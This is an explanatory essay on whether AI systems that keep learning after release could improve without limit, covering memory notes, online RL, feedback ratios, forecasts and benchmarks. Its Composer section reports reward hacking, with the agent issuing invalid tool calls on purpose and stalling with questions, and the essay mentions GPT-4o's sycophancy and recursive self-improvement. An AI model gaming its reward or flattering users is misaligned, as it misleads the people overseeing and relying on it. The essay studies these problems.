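# Could AI systems that keep learning from experience improve without limit?

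## Learning after release and what would count as a runaway

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after an AI system's release, without the loss of abilities the system already had. People routinely learn this way. A new bookkeeper, for example, is slow in the first week and far better by the sixth month. Most large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and software agents, do not. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this lack a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. Adding continual learning raises another worry, that a system learning from millions of conversations at once might use each improvement to learn better, and so improve faster and faster.

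### Weights, training and release

A language model is a neural network whose abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. The weights start out random. Training adjusts them, first so that the network predicts a huge body of text and then so that it behaves usefully. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they earn a higher score, called the reward.

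At release, the developer puts the finished weights on its servers, and many identical copies begin answering customers. The weights then stay fixed while people use them, so the product is a frozen model. Praise or complaints in a chat don't change them, as Transformer points out. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for programmers using its Claude models, guarantees that the weights behind a given model name never change and that an updated version gets a new name. Behaviour can still shift slightly, because the company may alter the software around the model, such as its safety filters. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) still described a language model as "trained once and frozen". There are exceptions, such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool and has updated its model from live use as often as every five hours.

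Suppose a company uses an assistant of this kind to file its invoices. On Monday the assistant books a software subscription under office supplies, and an accountant tells it that the company books subscriptions under IT costs. Whether the correction helps on Tuesday depends on where it is stored.

### Three places to keep a lesson

The accountant's correction first enters the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it works from. The window holds the instructions, the documents and the conversation so far. With the correction there, the assistant will probably file the next subscription correctly. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to material in the session without any change to its weights. It is fast, but it lasts only for the session. Performance can also drop sharply as the text grows, even when all of it still fits in the window, according to *Memory-Centric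 Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026).

A lesson lasts longer in the harness, the software around a model, which includes its instructions, tools, memory files and control logic. The assistant can write "software subscriptions go under IT costs" into a file, and the harness can show the model that line at the start of every later session. Claude Code, a programming agent, already works like this. According to Anthropic's manual, each session begins with a fresh context window, into which the program loads notes that Claude wrote from earlier corrections. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first, and the files stay on one machine. The publication Transformer compares a model with such notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Choosing what to record is hard because, as Anthropic's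 *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains, Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic uses a process it calls "dreaming" to organise the stored memories and correct mistakes in them.

A model can improve by keeping notes, even if its weights don't change. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each. The agents could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, the agent turned the feedback into a short rule of the form "when this, then that" and stored it. When the feedback was only whether the attempt was right or wrong, the model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same model without memory. When the feedback on failed attempts also included the correct sequence of actions, it succeeded 2.6 times as often, and it solved 22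 of the 84 requests that the model without memory never solved. The authors work for the company that makes the memory system. Because the agents repeated the same requests, the result is good evidence that an agent can remember a correction and use it when the same case returns, but much weaker evidence about cases the agent has never met.

The third place is the weights. The assistant's developer could combine the accountant's correction with many others and train the model further on them. If the developer does this with reinforcement learning on the model's behaviour in live use, and often releases updated versions, the method is called online RL. Once a lesson is in the weights, the assistant can apply it without having to find it in a file. The lesson may also carry over to new cases, so that the assistant files a cloud-storage bill correctly although nobody mentioned cloud storage.

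An accountant can delete a line from a file of notes, but once training has spread an experience across a model's weights, it becomes much harder to find, date or remove, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*. Training a network on something new can also make it lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The assistant might master subscriptions and get worse at reading invoices in French. Researchers have partial remedies. Notes can be effectively forgotten too, if a rule ranks too low in the search results for the assistant to retrieve it. They can also be applied to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a shared memory may add a lesson from one kind of programming task to the instructions for another.

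### What makes a continual learner

Writers use "continual learning" for all of this or only for the last part of it, and much apparent disagreement comes from that. A working definition comes from *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Its authors also surveyed a handful of AI safety researchers, whose forecasts of when such agents would arrive lay very far apart. In the version they put to the respondents, an agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it:

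- undergoes online, persistent updates during deployment (that is, while in use);
- learns new capabilities efficiently from those updates;
- does not catastrophically forget existing capabilities in the process.

Persistence is almost a yes-or-no matter, since a correction made on Monday is either still there on Tuesday or it isn't. Sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience, comes in degrees. A good bookkeeper needs one correction, so an assistant that needs four hundred has poor sample efficiency, even if it eventually learns. Forgetting also comes in degrees.

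In two survey comments, respondents objected that this wording seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes skill files for itself. The objection is understandable, because machine-learning researchers mostly use "online" updates and new "capabilities" to describe training, and a rule about IT costs looks more like a fact the assistant has looked up than a capability it has gained. The published version replaces "online" with "constantly" and refers to "knowledge and capabilities". *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* then counts Claude Code's memory files as an early form of continual learning.

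The wider reading of "learning" seems better. If an accountant no longer has to repeat herself to her assistant, it has learned something, whether the lesson is stored in notes or in weights. But the two mechanisms may have very different limits. The same series argues that some kinds of learning will need new weights, because language models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material in the context window. A finding about learning through notes therefore doesn't automatically apply to learning through weights.

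### The feedback ratio

An assistant can keep learning without becoming a runaway. Whether it becomes one depends on how much it gains from each round of learning compared with the round before.

Doublings are a convenient unit for comparing gains. For the invoice assistant, we can count doublings in the number of invoices it files per mistake. Going from 10 to 20 is one doubling, and from 20 to 40 is another. Percentage accuracy would be a poor measure because it cannot exceed 100%. Each round lasts a fixed time, such as a month. The feedback ratio is the gain from one round divided by the gain from the round before, both in doublings.

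Suppose the first month adds 2 doublings, making the assistant four times as good. If the ratio of each month's gain to the previous month's is 0.8, the second month adds 1.6 doublings, the third 1.28, and the fourth about 1.02. The assistant keeps improving, but the total never exceeds 10 doublings. In general, if the first gain is *g* and the ratio is a constant *r* below 1, the total is at most *g* / (1 − *r*), here 2 / 0.2. If the ratio is exactly 1, every month adds 2 doublings, which is steady exponential growth. If it is above 1, each month adds more doublings than the last.

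| Feedback ratio | Doublings after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 9.9 | never passes 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | grows at a steady rate |
| 1.2 | 14.9 | 51.9 | 373 | grows ever faster |

A runaway gain is improvement in which each round makes the next one larger, so that the feedback ratio stays above one. A few rounds above one are not enough, because the ratio can exceed one while a new method is still being refined and then fall below it permanently.

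Even with a ratio below one, the total improvement can be very large. Ten doublings is a factor of 1,024, and at a ratio of 0.95 the ceiling is 40 doublings, a factor of about a trillion. The fact that the series converges would matter little to people affected by a change that large. If the ratio stays below one but rises towards it, as with gains of 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, the total has no ceiling, though it grows more and more slowly. So improvement can continue without limit and still not be a runaway.

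Measuring progress over rounds of fixed calendar length also reveals speedups that come from more frequent updates. If a developer switches from monthly to weekly updates and each still adds 2 doublings, the gain per update stays the same, but progress per month rises about fourfold.

A rising score also does not by itself show that each gain helps produce the next. Fan and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and let it use its own reasoning to edit them, without ordinary training. On 490 mathematics problems not used in any session, the accuracy of the version in use rose from 57.2% to 61.3% after the second session and to 63.8% after the eighth. In five of the eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit. Every session began from the original weights, so the eighth session found a better edit than the second but did not build on it. The experiment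 showed, remarkably, that a model can raise its accuracy by editing its own weights, but it did not measure the feedback ratio.

### Four outcomes that the debate runs together

People who expect great things from learning after release may have any of four futures in mind.

The mildest possibility is a one-off jump. A company has a limited number of filing rules, so after the assistant learns them over a few months and its mistakes fall by three quarters, it has little more to learn. If this happened in every office in the same year, the effect on the economy could be enormous, even if no improvement led to another.

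Steady compounding needs more than that. There must always be more to learn, and each month's lessons must add about as many doublings as the previous month's, so that the ratio stays near one. Acceleration is runaway gain in the strict sense, and it requires a reason for a better system to gain more next month than it did this month. In the invoice office, the most obvious effect works against acceleration, because the assistant receives fewer corrections as it makes fewer mistakes.

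The last outcome, a lasting lead for one company, concerns the gap between competitors rather than how fast either improves. If two developers follow the same path without copying each other, and one starts two rounds earlier, the size of its lead after its tenth round depends on the ratio. At a ratio of 0.8, the lead has shrunk to 0.6 doublings, which makes the leader about one and a half times as good as its rival. At 1, the lead holds at 4 doublings, or sixteenfold, and at 1.2 it has grown to almost 19 doublings. Feedback can thus create a lasting lead, but so can more ordinary advantages, such as exclusive access to customers' corrections. Copying can undo a lead. When Tablan and colleagues let each of their two models read the notes the other had built up, success rates rose by about 22 percentage points for Mistral Large and about 7 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with each model's results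 without memory.

### The links of the loop

For learning after release to become a runaway, a gain has to travel all the way round a loop.

Learning from experience starts with a signal in that experience that distinguishes good work from bad. The signal can be the accountant's correction or a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or whether the month's accounts balance. Any such score creates an incentive for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. For example, an assistant could make the accounts balance by posting every discrepancy to "miscellaneous".

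The next step is the update, which stores the lesson in notes or weights and may damage something else. The step after that is pooling, which combines what many copies of a model learn into one model that all of them use. Without pooling, ten thousand offices would each have to teach their own assistant the same thing. Claude Code's notes stay on one machine, so they aren't pooled unless somebody moves them.

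The final link is the effect on AI research. A pooled model that has become better at designing training methods, or at writing the code that runs them, may greatly improve the next round of learning. This is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces its own later improvements or its successors. Becoming better at filing invoices does nothing to improve the next round, except perhaps by bringing in customers. Programmers who use AI to build AI therefore provide much more of the relevant experience than an accounts department does.

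## The claim that learning from experience is the missing ingredient

Two essays from the first half of 2025 present learning from experience as what AI lacks, but for different reasons. One is about where useful training data will come from once models have learned what they can from human writing. The other is about why a model that knows so much still makes a poor employee. The difference matters because developers could act on most of the first argument without letting a released model learn.

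### Human data runs out, experience does not

The data argument comes from two veterans of reinforcement learning: David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In April 2025 Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Imitating people can make a model competent at many things, but probably not superhuman at the most important ones, because new theorems and technologies are not yet in anything people have written.
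2. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will.
3. Further progress therefore needs a source of data that gets better as the model gets better. A fixed recipe for producing artificial data won't do, since the model soon outgrows it.
4. An agent's own interaction with its environment is such a source.

They conclude that experience will become the main medium of improvement and will eventually dwarf the human data in today's systems.

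Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years in a formal language, which a computer can check line by line. The system then tried to prove statements itself, a proving program checked its attempts, and it learned from the results. It generated another 100 million proofs this way. The example fits the third premise well because a system that gets better at proving things can produce harder proofs to learn from.

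AlphaProof is good evidence that a model can go beyond its human examples when a program can check its work. It is weaker evidence about medicine or management, because a proof checker gives fast, reliable feedback and lets the system try the same problem as often as necessary. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this type, which beat people at Go and chess, never progressed from simulations with one exact goal to open-ended problems with many vague ones.

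They expect the agents that do make the leap to differ from chatbots in four ways:

- The agent works in one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice to the trend.
- It acts and observes through more than chat, for example by running programs, using a computer's screen or operating a telescope.
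- Its rewards are grounded, meaning that they come from the measured consequences of its actions and not from an expert's opinion of those actions beforehand.
- It plans and reasons in ways that it has learned from experience, beyond imitating human thought. A model trained only on the thinking of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and getting further took experiments.

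The argument depends mainly on grounded rewards, which come from the results of an action rather than an expert's opinion of it. If a model is rewarded when an expert prefers its answer, it cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate, so human judgement limits its performance. For example, an expert can rate a cake recipe by reading it, but only a report from someone who ate the cake measures how the recipe turned out.

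An agent that pursued a single measured quantity would make a bad general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose that users guide the reward. A separate neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a single number as the reward. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's reported satisfaction would adjust the reward network over time, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

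This brings human judgement back in at the top level, but people judge results, so the ceiling should be higher. It also relies on users to notice when the measured signals have stopped tracking what they want. A user would soon notice if an assistant pursued step counts at the expense of a bad knee, but not if it recommended a diet that caused harm only after ten years. Silver and Sutton think trial and error can often correct a bad reward, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

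Most of this does not require a model to keep learning after release. AlphaProof got its 100 million proofs from a proving program, not from customers. A developer can apply the same method to code, using tests to supply the reward, then freeze the weights and sell the result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics. The models had no written solutions to imitate, and Anthropic sells them with fixed weights. Of the four features, only the long stream requires a model to keep learning while in use, and Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that this adaptation can happen by any means, including in-context learning.

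The argument also concerns the supply of experience, not the speed of improvement. If experience improves along with the agent, there may always be more to learn, which is one thing steady compounding needs. But Silver and Sutton don't argue that the gains would grow from month to month, as a runaway requires, and they give a reason to doubt it. They suggest that dependence on physical experience "may provide a natural brake" on self-improvement. Drug trials, for example, take time however clever the drug's designer is.

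Sutton has another argument that applies more directly to released models. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, he and his former student Khurram Javed describe the "big world hypothesis", an idea that had circulated among researchers in Alberta for five or ten years. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains other agents, so every agent must rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to learn again when it moves to another part.

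The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers at those companies had surely needed to compare the simulator with the real world and fix it several times. In effect, the engineers learned from experience, and he would rather the agent did.

Sutton takes this as a case against frozen weights. The hypothesis is plausible, but the learning may not have to happen in the weights. For example, an invoice assistant in a new office has to learn that office's rules, but a line in a file of notes may be enough.

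### The saxophone lesson

The central question in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) is whether notes are enough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks.

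Patel argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that raw intelligence matters less. A language model can do some of this within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its suggestions are bad for the first four paragraphs or so. He then rewrites a paragraph to show the model what he wanted, and its next suggestion is good, but the model loses that understanding when the session ends.

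Patel uses an analogy to argue that writing better instructions would not solve the problem. Suppose a saxophone teacher sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote down what went wrong. The next student would read the notes and try to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but Patel argues that users have no other way to teach a language model.

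The analogy is convincing for skills that people cannot put into words. It is less convincing for office work that consists largely of facts and rules, because a rule about software subscriptions can be written down in full. The saxophone students are also beginners, whereas a language model already knows a great deal about most office tasks before it reads any instructions. Patel expects written summaries to work better in software engineering, which is mostly text. Even there, he found that Claude Code often undid a hard-won optimisation because the summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

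Patel therefore estimates that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. This figure is a personal judgement, not based on a calculation. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, who had said on Patel's podcast that companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years even if progress stalled.

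The same diagnosis makes Patel very optimistic about the longer run. Unlike human editors, copies of a model could merge what they learn, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He wrote that such an AI might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even without further progress in algorithms.

A million copies working eight hours a day would gather eight million hours of experience daily, or about 4,000 human working years. But ten thousand copies filing invoices would mostly repeat one another's experience, and where offices differ, one office's rules are of little use in the next. The claim also describes a very large jump more than an acceleration. Something else would have to make a system improve faster after it had mastered every existing job. Patel distinguished his scenario from one in which models rapidly build smarter successors,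 and in December 2025 he argued against expecting runaway gains.

### Whether more context would do

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied in August 2025 that Patel had mistaken a systems problem for a learning problem. Lambert argued that language models reason, though not as people do, and that they will likewise come to learn continually in a different way from people. He thought that trying to make them more human could hold the technology back. He expected longer context windows, better retrieval and stronger reasoning to produce a result indistinguishable from continual learning.

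Lambert's best point is that hardly anybody had tried putting all the relevant context of a job into a form that a model could easily read, and he knew of no one who had done it. Everything on his blog came to about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), by a language model's estimate. That would already have fit into the context window of some existing models. He expected better management of such material in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. He conceded that this kind of learning may not lead to the "superintelligence" that AI leaders talk about. His reply therefore counts against Patel's account of ordinary jobs much more than against the prospect of pooled learning.

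In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) made a similar case but offered more practical suggestions. If a few paragraphs of Patel's rewriting are enough to teach a model his style, Patel could collect examples and load them at the start of every session. If Claude Code forgets why an optimisation is there, a programmer can explain it in a comment, as programmers do for each other. Mowshowitz also thought the comparison with employees was unfair, because firms spend months or years training people, and almost nobody had put that much effort into training an AI for one position.

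Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, agreed that massive white-collar automation was unlikely without further progress, but he thought that something other than learning on the job limited AI at most useful tasks. He argued that in autonomous software engineering, the models of June 2025 could not match a person given three hours, which is too little time to learn much about an employer. The models failed because they were bad agents or got confused.

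Greenblatt also described the gap between human learning and reinforcement learning as a matter of degree. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Models judged their own work less reliably and needed more examples to learn, but they were improving on both. If he is right, learning on the job may arrive gradually rather than through a single breakthrough.

### Forecasts

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understands his channel and audience as a human editor would. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he would give even odds by the end of 2028. The two agreed about most of what would happen before then. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo chose the earlier date because he expected AI to speed up AI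 research first, so that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the same year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. In December, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said he expected a satisfying solution in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that he thought it would take about a decade to fix a list of faults in AI systems, including the lack of continual learning and poor use of computers.

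These forecasters did not all mean the same thing by learning from experience, so their forecasts are hard to score. As of December 2026, Douglas's forecast looks wrong if it required weights that update from each user's work. If keeping notes counts as learning, his forecast is easier to defend, because coding agents now do this routinely.

The LessWrong survey of AI safety researchers found little agreement. Ten people responded, one of whom did not want their answers presented. Of the seven who gave odds on widespread continual-learning agents within three years, five put them below 50%, including three who put them below 30%. Yet four of six thought the first transformative AIs would more likely than not be continual learners. (An AI counted as transformative if it could do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or account for most of its wages.) On each forecasting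 question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. The organisers called it a "fairly low-effort survey", and these fractions should not be treated as estimates of expert opinion.

### What models have done without it

Events since then provide a partial test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, together worth $144,000, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's.

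When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its successor, Fable 5.2.

Learning after release explains little or none of this rise. Fable 5.2 is better than Fable 5 because Anthropic trained it further, not because Fable 5 learned while in use. Developers may use records of customers' sessions in such training, but the company still does that training between releases. Mowshowitz remarked in February 2026 that models already learn continuously in this sense, since a better one arrives every few months. He added that anything a customer had trained into the old model would have to be trained into the new one.

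Part of the rise up to July came from the harness and the money spent on each project. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, describes a second agent that acted as a demanding client. This agent opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it passed or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. This is a kind of learning from feedback, but it doesn't require the model to retain anything after the project ends.

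A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was kept from doing paid work mainly by its lack of continual learning. The rise does not refute Patel's 25%, because that estimate assumed that progress had stopped. Freelance projects are also the kind of work where his argument predicts AI will have the least trouble. Each comes with a complete brief and the necessary files, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元. Most of the freelancers who set the standard did not have six months' experience inside the client's firm either.

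Work inside an organisation is a harder test, and the research group Epoch AI has tested AI agents on its own work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents three tasks that Epoch staff had done, and they failed all three (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). By October the group had added work such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as the staff do. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's grading criteria.

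A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, none of the six models she tested met the standard for employees on any task.

This fits Patel's view of models as clever outsiders, but the details suggest that they lack more than familiarity with the workplace. Hong found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A good contractor in her first week would avoid most of those mistakes. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but if models lacked only the ability to learn on the job, they should usually reach that level. The failures look more like the fault that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, when he said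 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But people may acquire the judgement to avoid such mistakes through years of experience.

Neither test isolates the effect of learning from experience. A test that did would give the same model the same new tasks with and without months of experience in the organisation. The bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues came close, but its agents repeated the same requests. On present evidence, a great deal of valuable work does not require learning after release. It is still unclear whether jobs that take people half a year to master require it.

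### Patel's case in 2026

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) restates his argument to account for how far frozen models have come. He begins with the bet he thinks the leading companies are making, which is that training models on millions of tasks with verifiable rewards will produce a general problem-solver. On this view, wasteful training hardly matters, because the company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Fixed weights don't matter either, if six months of experience on the job can fit into the context window.

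Patel replies that a verifiable reward is not enough. A task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Programming is grindable because each copy can have its own version of the same software, but ordering something on Amazon is not, because the company would detect and block a thousand bots. Patel thinks this helps explain why progress in operating computers had been slower than in coding.

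He also expected models to overcome that obstacle once they could build good imitations of common websites to practise on. By September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for an earlier model that took nearly twice as long per task. Court cases, election campaigns and new businesses are harder to imitate. Their results may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election to find out which speech won it.

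Patel argues that for such work, the only source of lessons is scarce real-world experience, which AI companies discard. He estimates that 30 to 50% of their computing power goes to serving users, and that the model learns nothing from nearly all of it. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student whose university keeps assigning case studies and never allows an internship.

Patel's opponents propose longer context windows, and he argues against them by calculating the memory they would need. While Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, reads a text, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for every token. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token it was trained on, some 35 million times less. An hour of video comes to about a million tokens, so at Llama's rate a model would need 320 gigabytes to keep that hour in context. Patel takes this to mean that lasting learning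 must compress experience into the weights, much as people seem to remember the point of a meeting and forget the wording.

The calculation is a strong argument against keeping everything, but a weaker one against Lambert's proposal, in which the assistant would search its records and load only what it needs. Patel grants that researchers have several working ideas for shrinking this working data, and he does not think the network's design is the main bottleneck.

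Patel sees sample efficiency as a greater difficulty. A model can learn a user's taste from one rewritten paragraph in its context, but it needs far more examples to learn the same thing in its weights. The online learners that companies have released so far therefore learn one thing from all their users. Cursor's code-completion model, for instance, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits programmers accept. Patel had not yet seen a model whose weights learn different things for different users. The possible workarounds he discusses are training a model to match what it could do at the end of a long session and letting it practise in simulations that it builds.

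Patel's sketch of the end of 2027 adds a reason, missing from the 2025 essay, why one round of learning might help the next. A model can learn from doing a job only if it is already competent enough for people to give it that job. Training on verifiable tasks makes it good enough for similar work. Learning from that work makes it good enough for work that is a little less similar, and so on. Each gain therefore opens up new experience, but familiar work provides fewer and fewer corrections. The feedback ratio depends on which effect is larger, and Patel does not estimate this.

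In the sketch, the AI works beside its user for a week. At the end, the user gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and if it's a thumbs up, the model stores what it learned. That rating gives at most one bit of information about forty hours of work, so nearly everything the model learns would have to come from what happened during the week.

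## What a model can learn from its users

A common worry is that users' feedback contains too little information and arrives too slowly to teach a model much. An extreme case is a thumbs up after forty hours of work. Several companies have trained models on live use, and their published results partly support this worry. But how much a model learns also depends on what the company counts as feedback.

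### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab is a code-completion model that handles more than 400 million requests a day. It predicts a programmer's next edit every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained how Cursor trains the model on those key presses.

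Cursor's engineers wanted fewer bad suggestions, because these break a programmer's concentration. Making the model smarter isn't enough, because the code often gives no clue to what the programmer will do next. In those cases it is best to suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, seems to have handled this in 2022 with a separate filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features and hid it if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when to make no suggestion.

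In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts its suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. A suggestion is therefore worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% it earns 0.15 on average, and at 10% it loses 0.15. The reward in actual use also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

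Cursor trains the model on this reward with a reinforcement learning method that requires data from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and see how users respond to it. One such step took 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for 25 to 33 million requests to arrive.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

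So Cursor Tab mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. That helps people who use it all day, but the figures give little evidence that the model got better at writing code. The gain also looks like a one-off, since the model can't cut more bad suggestions than it was making.

### Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does larger jobs that involve reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. Companies usually train such agents in simulated programming environments. These environments can simulate the computer well, but the user is much harder to simulate, so Cursor began to train Composer on real sessions too.

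Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version of Composer and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version for signs that it has got worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

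Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which gave some users the new version of Composer and others the old. With the new version, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%.

The first two gains are small. A 3.13% fall in dissatisfied messages equals about 0.05 doublings, so it would take 22 such falls in a row to halve them. Cursor did not publish how many cycles produced the gains, so it is unclear whether 22 falls would take months or years.

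Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. To act on files, the model issues tool calls, which are commands in a fixed format. Cursor at first threw away any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

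In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the code it wrote and it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. The rate of editing would have collapsed if the engineers had not caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

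Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating produces a higher score. Real users object because they have work to finish, so each hack in effect becomes a bug report. The argument is persuasive for coding, where someone who asked for an edit and got a fourth question instead knows something is wrong. In other products, users may not notice the fault, or may even like it.

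### How much use it takes to see a small gain

The Composer team calls its training signal noisy and needs large batches of data before progress shows. A rough calculation helps explain why. Suppose half of Composer's edits normally stay in the code, and a new version raises this by 2.28%, to 51.14%. By convention, an A/B test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. A standard rule of thumb puts the number of trials needed in each arm at 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the baseline rate and *d* is the difference. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.0114, that comes to about 31,000.

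One person who gives the agent 20 tasks a week would take about 30 years to fill one arm. A hundred thousand such people would fill both arms in about five hours. These figures assume that 50% of edits normally stay in the code. If 90% did, about 3,400 trials per arm would be enough, but one person would still need more than three years to fill each arm.

This calculation is for testing whether a change helped, using yes-or-no outcomes. Training can use such outcomes without testing every change separately, and a sentence from a user can contain far more information than a yes or a no. So although one person's reactions are far too few to tune a model's general behaviour, an explanation from that person can teach it a rule, such as the accountant's rule about subscriptions.

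Because *d* is squared in the formula, a gain half as large takes four times as many trials to confirm. If each round of a feedback loop improves the model less than the last, the company needs rapidly growing amounts of use just to find out whether the latest round worked.

### Ratings that reward the wrong thing

More users reduce random noise in feedback, but they don't help if people consistently reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

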